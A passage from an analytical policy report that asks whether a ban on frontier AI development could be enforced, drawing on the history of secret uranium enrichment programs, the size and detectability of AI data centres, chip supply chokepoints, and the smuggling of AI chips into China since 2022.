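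The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, addresses undeclared work more directly. Countries that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the workshops that make centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take samples there. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 and followed it for a time but never ratified it.

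### How long hidden programs lasted

The IAEA adopted the protocol because of what had happened in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s, but for about nine years it also ran a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Its main method separated the isotopes with giant electromagnets, a technique the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* explains that Iraq chose this method because it was relatively simple and the magnet material was easy to buy without running into restrictions.

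This method uses about ten times as much electricity as diffusion, or an average of about 14 megawatts to enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year. The program escaped notice even though it used one of the most energy-intensive methods ever tried. Outsiders learned its extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, from a defector and from inspectors with sweeping new powers. Iraq had also begun work on centrifuges in 1987 and tested one shortly before the war with help from several German engineers, but it had not made a bomb.

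Controls failed in a different way with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco. He used them to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. From 1987, he and his associates sold old designs and parts to other governments for about 16 years. Iran and Libya bought them, and North Korea also dealt with Khan. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting.

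Libya's dealings with the network lasted about six years. American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 the authorities seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. That December Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, agreed to give up the program, which had never produced a working enrichment plant. Much of the equipment went to the United States, and a photograph in Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* shows President George W. Bush inspecting it at Oak Ridge.

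Iran's enrichment program stayed secret for about 15 years after its first purchases in 1987. An Iranian exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002, and Iran confirmed it the following February. Construction there had begun only a year or two earlier, and the main plant was not yet running. Inspectors then discovered earlier enrichment experiments that Iran should have reported.

Iran's next hidden plant was at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA about it. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for several years. Iran said construction had started in 2007, while satellite images suggested an earlier date, so inspectors had gone at least two years without knowing about it. The plant had not yet begun to enrich uranium.

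North Korea disclosed its enrichment plant itself. In November 2010 officials at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 working centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, enough for one or two bombs. They said construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. American officials had suspected a secret enrichment program since 2002, but as late as 2008 no evidence of a plant had emerged. The hall was at one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. North Korea had probably practised somewhere else first, because it filled the hall with working centrifuges in about a year and a half.

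These programs were revealed by defectors, exiles, spies and, in North Korea's case, the government itself, not by routine inspections. The Hoover Institution similarly concluded from Iraq and North Korea's earlier nuclear work that satellites and other technical means aren't enough to find secret programs without human sources and a right to inspect suspicious sites. Even countries that aren't technically advanced can keep such secrets for a decade or more, and the Soviet Union hid a far larger biological weapons program for even longer.

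However, most of the secret programs were discovered before they had produced a weapon. Iraq, Libya and Iran were all still short of a bomb at that point, because enrichment is slow to master even when it is easy to hide. Iran did not produce even a minute amount of reactor-grade uranium in a complete cascade until April 2006, 19 years after it bought its first designs. A control system that takes 15 years to detect a program can therefore still be useful, but only if the program needs longer than that to produce a weapon.

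These cases can't show how often concealment works, since nobody can count the plants that remain hidden. They also leave out governments that considered building a secret plant but decided the risk of discovery was too high.

### Iran since June 2025

After the Fordow plant was exposed, Iran enriched uranium under inspection. An agreement in 2015 limited it to low levels of enrichment, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018 and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, which takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade. Inspectors could still measure how much of this uranium Iran had.

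They lost that knowledge when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over twelve days in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. But Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA last estimated the stock at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

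A fourth plant may also have survived. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

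Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal. The head of the IAEA then indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran insisted that the visits wait for a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Fighting resumed on 7 July. Murphy reported that in the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting, the only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. That month Iran's top security official repeated that the country would not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists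 Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Inspectors have not been allowed to visit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) describes satellite images showing continued activity there in mid-2026, while the bombed plants were mostly quiet. Sutherland and Cleary (2026), in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*, report that a journalist asked Trump in July whether Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. He replied that it might have, but that the United States had no record of it. He said that the uranium was what mattered and that "We follow the material."

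The IAEA, however, can't currently establish where that material is. The strikes confirmed that a government with good intelligence and a strong air force can wreck large enrichment plants if it knows where they are. But they also ended the inspections that had tracked the plants' output, which is much easier to move than a plant. As a result, outsiders know less about the enriched material, the most dangerous part of Iran's program, than they did before the bombing.

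### Does restraint come from controls or from politics?

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that governments rely too heavily on controlling equipment. He considers the basic centrifuge of the 1960s within reach of nearly every country, without foreign help or restricted materials. It is inefficient by commercial standards, but a government that wants a few bombs doesn't have to compete on price. Building such a centrifuge once required the best engineering of the day, but ordinary manufacturing has improved enormously since then, and a country starting out still needs only the same basic machine.

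He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology was a real barrier at first but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. By his count, reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very modest staff and technical resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Once-secret studies by the American and British governments also supported his view.

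Most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not build a bomb. Kemp argues that such countries held back because they valued their trade and security ties with the United States and others more than a weapon they did not urgently need, and because many had come to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate. He therefore favors putting more effort into reducing the threats that make governments want a bomb and into ostracizing leaders who seek one.

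He would still keep some export controls. They slow the spread of more advanced centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, such as plutonium. They also hinder governments that run research programs badly, and he gives Libya and possibly Iraq as examples.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, was broadly sympathetic. But in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he also noted that American specialists had argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons, and he doubted that one article would settle the argument.

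The history of the Khan network casts doubt on Kemp's claim that almost any country can build centrifuges unaided. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all relied on foreign designs, and Iraq's centrifuge work floundered until the German engineers arrived. These countries may have used foreign help only because it was easier. But Iran still needed 19 years with that help, which suggests that the work is harder than a list of successful programs implies, at least for a country that has to buy parts illicitly and hide what it is doing. Italy and Sweden had advanced industries and much less to hide, so their success is weaker evidence about what an isolated government could do in secret.

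Controls and motives also affect each other. A government deciding whether to seek a bomb has to consider how long it would take, what it would cost and who might find out, and export controls and inspections affect all three. Inspections can also reassure its neighbours, since a country has less reason to start its own weapons program if it can see that its rival's uranium is still in reactor fuel. Some of the political restraint that Kemp describes may therefore depend on the controls he thinks have been overrated.

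In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Pakistan is the only country whose first bomb used uranium from centrifuges, though the machines have been within reach of many others for half a century. North Korea is the only country to have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and tested a weapon.

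That is a far better record than any government achieved against cocaine or methamphetamine, even though an enrichment plant that could supply a bomb can be small and inspectors have repeatedly missed secret programs. The most likely explanation is that most governments did not want a bomb badly enough to accept the cost and the risk of discovery. Advocates of an AI ban who cite the uranium precedent are therefore relying on governments' willingness to go without the technology, as well as on inspectors' ability to find secret facilities.

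## Does making frontier AI resemble making alcohol and drugs or enriching uranium?

On most of the properties that shaped the earlier bans, training a new frontier model is closer to enriching uranium than to brewing alcohol. It can't be done in a home kitchen, and it takes far more money, equipment and electricity than enriching uranium for a bomb. It resembles the giant wartime plant at Oak Ridge more than the small centrifuge plants that came later, and it is harder to hide than those smaller plants. The resemblance applies only to training new models, because adapting or running an existing one takes much less money, equipment and electricity.

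### A dozen developers with very large bills

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, covers the computing power used by five of the top AI developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, while SpaceXAI, which used the least of the five, was using about 615,000. These estimates are rough, and the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

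Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* counts six leading AI companies in China, which brings the total to about a dozen. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international rules could focus on five to ten companies. The United States had over a hundred times as many breweries as there are leading AI companies, even before Prohibition scattered the alcohol trade among small producers.

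The list could grow. Epoch AI has projected that developers will have trained over 200 models with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030, up from about 30 at the start of 2027. One company can make several of these models, but as computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to cross any fixed threshold.

For now the cost keeps most of them out. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. With modern centrifuges, that much electricity could enrich uranium for more than 1,200 bombs. The money would pay for two dozen of the basic centrifuge plants that Kemp priced at $20 million each. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and still puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4.

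Most of the expense comes before the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and artificial training data. A competitor who learned what had worked could therefore repeat the result for a fraction of the cost.

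This saving helps imitators as long as the leading companies keep working in the open. If a ban stopped those companies, a hidden developer could still copy what they had already done, but to go any further it would have to pay for its own failures.

### How large the sites are

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts (MW) and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100 chips. Modern centrifuges would need an average of under 30 kilowatts to enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year, so Colossus 2 draws over 40,000 times as much. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI found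 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

However, these sites are much larger than a single training run requires. Companies also use them to serve customers and run many smaller jobs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for research and development and about half to serve around a billion users. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest single training run at over 100 MW, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 draws. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, which assumes an H100 rents for around $2 an hour, implies about 240 million chip-hours, or 100 days on 100,000 chips.

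A secret developer with no customers could therefore use a much smaller site than those in the news, but it would still need as much electricity as a small city.

### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares producing AI models with producing enriched uranium. Mines produce uranium ore, which is processed into a concentrate called yellowcake and then enriched to make reactor fuel or weapons material. Similarly, factories make chips, which developers use to train a model that may or may not have dangerous capabilities. Both processes are long, difficult, expensive and possible to monitor, and their products have both peaceful and harmful uses.

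A footnote adds that an AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is the machine that does the processing, and the material it processes is data. A data centre is then like an enrichment plant. This difference affects enforcement because a stolen chip, like a stolen centrifuge, can be used for job after job until it wears out, while a stolen batch of weapons-grade uranium can go into a bomb only once.

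Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track chips much as they track nuclear material, with serial numbers, tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite images. They also explain that nuclear controls focus on enrichment capacity because it determines a country's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

A similar calculation for AI suggests there might be little warning. If Colossus 2 devoted all its chips to one training run and used them as efficiently as xAI did for Grok 4, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week. It would pass the treaty draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in under half an hour. The owners of a declared data centre, like those of a declared centrifuge plant, could therefore switch to forbidden work faster than diplomats could respond. Inspectors would have to continuously monitor what the chips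 were doing, rather than visit occasionally.

Nuclear inspectors also have tools that would not work on chips. Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder than nuclear material to detect at ports and borders because they are not radioactive. Many nuclear inspections rely on matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium.

This may matter less than it seems for finding secret sites, since defectors, exiles and spies exposed most of the hidden enrichment programs. It is a bigger problem at sites inspectors already know about. They can test uranium to see how far a plant has enriched it, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions.

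The intended use of an AI model is also harder to judge. Uranium enriched to 90% has few uses besides weapons, so the enrichment level is evidence of what its owner intends. Sastry and colleagues point out that a highly capable model has far more uses. Inspectors could not learn as much about a model from any single measurement as they can about uranium from its enrichment level.

### Who supplies the chips

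Governments have fewer companies to watch in the chip industry than in the nuclear industry. According to Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the main chokepoints in AI chip production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

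These suppliers would be hard to replace. ASML's machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt. The supplement estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to reproduce the whole supply chain.

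But methamphetamine also had a chokepoint, and controls on it did not last, partly because of the lawful trade in cold medicines. AI chips have a large lawful market too. The five developers above were using about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that some 16 million were in operation worldwide, so over 60% of the world's AI computing power was going to other users. Unless a ban also stopped most of that use, chip factories would still have plenty of customers.

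In one respect, governments would find AI chips easier to control than cold medicines: most of the chips go to a few very large buyers, whereas millions of people buy cold medicines a packet at a time. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. This advantage might not last once the large buyers began to sell their old chips.

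China is also developing its own supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about four months, if the chips worked equally well together. The site draws 170 MW. It uses roughly two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing, so relying on Huawei's chips would make a secret project easier to notice.

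Huawei's main shortage is memory. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but that should fall to 11 times by 2028. The governments that host ASML, TSMC and the memory makers can therefore slow China's chip production but not stop it. If China joined a ban, its chip factories would be another place to count chips, but if it didn't, they would be a source of supply that other governments couldn't shut off.

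### How small a hidden data centre could be

Controlling the factories would not deal with chips people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, divide enforcement into three problems. Governments have to stop monitored data centres from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go only to monitored data centres, and find existing chips their owners have hidden.

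According to the paper, governments could solve the problems of monitored sites and new chips, because as a last resort they could cut the power to a site or halt chip production. This is a judgement about technical feasibility. The paper does not consider whether legal, commercial or political obstacles would get in the way first, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

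Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Using Epoch AI's data, they report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) can be traced to the companies that own them, but only 15% of the total can be traced to particular sites. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, Chinese owners held about 1.1 million, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

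They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in ten days. But there is no sign that anyone has gathered the missing chips in one place, and doing so would create a site almost as conspicuous as the largest in the world. The estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips.

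The 15% figure is out of date. By September 2026 Epoch AI had found sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. It looks for sites in news reports, company announcements and social media, then studies satellite images and building permits. If one research institute can find nearly half of the world's capacity from public sources, intelligence agencies can presumably find more. However, most owners were not trying to hide these sites, and many had announced them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* also warns that sites under 100 MW are harder to find and may together use a lot of power.

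Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 MW. A data centre of that size needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

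Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power around the clock, which makes data centres harder to pick out.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively hid them, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

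Even so, 10 MW is about 350 times the power modern centrifuges would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year. The electricity for those centrifuges would run only about 30 H100s, which would take about 900 years to repeat Grok 4's training. A government could enrich that uranium in a building that draws less power than a supermarket, but it could not train a frontier model there with anything like today's methods.

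Building underground would help an enrichment plant more than a data centre. The If Anyone Builds It supplement estimates that a mountain complex with its own diesel generators might power 10,000 advanced chips but would need about one tanker of fuel a day. However, Iraq's secret nuclear program went unnoticed despite needing about 14 MW to make one bomb a year, so power use shouldn't be relied on too heavily to detect hidden sites.

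The treaty draft's limits are much harder to enforce by satellite. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would need nearly three years to repeat Grok 4's training but would pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in just over two days. Even the 100 chips in a container would pass it in less than eight months. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that spreading a training run over many small sites is feasible at lower scales but becomes much more expensive near the frontier.

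A government that wanted to enforce the 10²⁴ limit would therefore have to rely mainly on chip records, declarations and informants. The danger of undetected work would depend on how much computing power superintelligence requires, which nobody knows. The If Anyone Builds It supplement, which offers only first-draft ideas, suggests that governments could quite possibly find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. That is reasonable for today's frontier models, but it doesn't establish whether governments could detect the training of a system that needs a hundredth as many chips.

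### Who would pay for it

Illegal brewers and drug dealers could start small and fund each batch with earnings from the last. A hidden AI developer would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and probably billions on research, before it had anything new to sell.

A secret developer would also have trouble finding customers. Leading developers pay for their computing with investors' money and revenue from people and businesses who use their products openly. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A secret developer could not advertise to those customers or raise money on the stock market. Existing AI services might also remain legal, as the If Anyone Builds It supplement envisages, and most people would probably make do with them, much as American Quaalude users turned to other sedatives.

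A government could pay for frontier training without any customers, as governments have done for nuclear weapons. A company might also continue training in secret if its investors expected the ban to be short. But the cycle of high prices and new suppliers that kept the drug trade going would be much weaker for frontier training.

| | Alcohol and drugs | Uranium enrichment | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
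| **Number of producers** | Very many small ones, though a few factories make some ingredients | Four companies have almost all commercial capacity; 14 countries have acquired centrifuges by Kemp's count | About a dozen leading companies |
| **Smallest workable scale** | A kitchen, a field or a small laboratory | For one bomb a year, a plant the size of a cafeteria, costing perhaps $20 million | For a run like Grok 4's, 100,000 H100s for 100 days, costing about $490 million |
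| **Inputs** | Mostly ordinary goods and land; some drugs need controlled chemicals | Uranium and specialised equipment, with 6 to 59 makers of each controlled good | Advanced chips, with one to three main suppliers at key steps and a large lawful market |
| **Visibility** | Low for each small producer | Under 30 kilowatts for one bomb a year with modern centrifuges; some programs stayed secret for a decade or more | Over 100 MW for the largest training run; satellites are reliable down to about 10 MW |
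| **Who wants the product** | Millions of people who buy repeatedly | Power companies for fuel; a few governments for weapons | Companies with many lawful customers; governments |

The enrichment column would have looked very different in 1945, when the Oak Ridge plant was closer in scale to frontier AI today. Centrifuges made smaller plants possible within about two decades, and the scale needed for AI could shrink faster. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years. Satellites start to miss data centres of that size.

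Developers have so far used most of these savings to build better models, so the frontier has kept growing. Belfield assumes this will continue in his case for controlling chips. He says the case would be much weaker if larger models stopped bringing large improvements, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing developers need.

### Adapting and running existing models

Developers can change what a model does by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. The treaty draft would ban fine-tuning runs above 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for training a new model. A small company or a wealthy individual could afford sixteen H100 chips, the most the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility, and those chips would reach the fine-tuning limit in under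 five months.

Running a model takes even less computing if it has few users. A service with a billion users needs an enormous amount, but the computers can be in many different places. Each copy of a model can answer its users independently, so many small operators could together serve as many people as a large company. Illegal brewing similarly spread among small producers after the big breweries closed.

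Sastry and colleagues regard the release of model weights as a serious threat to controls on computing power, because someone with moderate expertise could then use a powerful model without training it. They find no obvious parallel in the nuclear case, where instructions for building a bomb are of little use without the uranium. Published models are therefore more like alcohol and drugs than uranium. Most people who broke the Sanders–Casar bill's possession clause by keeping copies would not own any equipment that a satellite could find.

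The distinction between running a model and developing a new one could also become less clear. The If Anyone Builds It supplement warns that control could become especially difficult once AI systems can automate parts of AI research, because people could easily copy them and might not need much hardware to run them. The sponsors of the American bill believe that current models can already automate research. A hidden group with such a model would still need chips to test its ideas, and OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests that experiments can take much more computing than the final training run. But the group could employ far fewer human researchers, so fewer people might inform on it.

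## What does the existing black market in AI chips show?

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the best AI chips to China, with a changing list of exceptions. This partial ban on the main input to frontier AI is the closest thing to a trial of the controls that a superintelligence ban would need. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of the chips into China, and Chinese companies have legally rented many more in other countries.

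### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued its first rule restricting AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. A second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the limits, and sold almost $18 billion worth to China. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

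In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which is better than the H100. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* had officials begin judging applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming they would refuse. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule's cap on total sales would let in about 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. But Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

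The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The Commerce Secretary had decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also restricts the rental of chips to Chinese companies and cancels most of a January 2025 plan to license advanced chips worldwide, which BIS had not enforced.

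### How many chips have reached China

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the figure for 2024 at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers started from cases reported in the press and simulated different assumptions about how many similar operations existed and how many chips each one shipped. They also found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers these claims unreliable.

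The most thorough estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. About three-quarters of the total arrived in 2025.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in known cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold in a year, which gave about 700,000.

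The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesswork. The first assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, a rate Epoch AI based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. Most of the trade is already known if investigators have found 80% of it, but the true total is several times larger than the known cases if they have found only 10%. The second follows CNAS's method for counting sellers, so it is not a fully independent check on the earlier estimate.

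Customs records provide further evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a similar gap for servers made in Taiwan. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China.

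Some of those servers are ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China. But the average price of those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000–450,000, which is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, estimate the value at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone. They believe that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw over 1.5 gigawatts, more than the computing equipment at Colossus 2.

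The shipments that investigators can document individually add up to far less than this. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. It said this total almost certainly understated the trade, because it had used only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

### The largest cases

The biggest American prosecution involves Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged one of the company's co-founders with smuggling servers to China. Prosecutors say the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of equipment, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received the servers. Grunewald points out that they would have needed over 100 MW of data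 centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

The other American cases on Epoch AI's list are much smaller. The Hao Global case, which led to a plea deal, involved 1,776 H100s, the ALX Solutions case about 1,600, and the Janford Realtor case 400 older chips. Singapore is prosecuting a larger case over servers worth $390 million. The head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused there of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

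Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, has attracted the most attention. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, a Megaspeed executive separately helped arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many came from Megaspeed.

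Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's known cases. If Megaspeed's missing chips never left its warehouses, the known total falls from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Either way, most of the known trade passed through a few very large customers of American companies. Grunewald notes that in most cases a little-known company bought far more chips than its business seemed to need. A supplier that looked into its customers' plans could have noticed this, whereas sugar merchants in the 1920s had little hope of working out which customers were making moonshine.

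### How much computing power that is

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips account for about a third of all the computing power in China, with the rest coming from legal imports and the country's own factories. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for more than half.

Smugglers probably brought more AI computing power into China in 2025 than Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. A B300 does the work of a little over two H100s, so that is very roughly 150,000–400,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025, and for which the hardware was known, were trained on Chinese chips.

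The smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's total stock. That share may have changed considerably since, because new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026.

A small share of the world's chips is still a lot for one developer. The 660,000 H100-equivalents are slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. In a single cluster, they would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 15 days. There is no evidence that anyone has brought them together. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and the largest deals journalists have described were for a few thousand.

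### What a banned chip costs

Epoch AI puts black-market prices at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. In one deal, a broker sold servers worth around $50 million for $103 million, and in another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of only 28%. CNAS also cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* story headlined "Nvidia's AI Chips are Cheaper to Rent in China Than US". Chips that had already reached China were evidently not severely scarce then.

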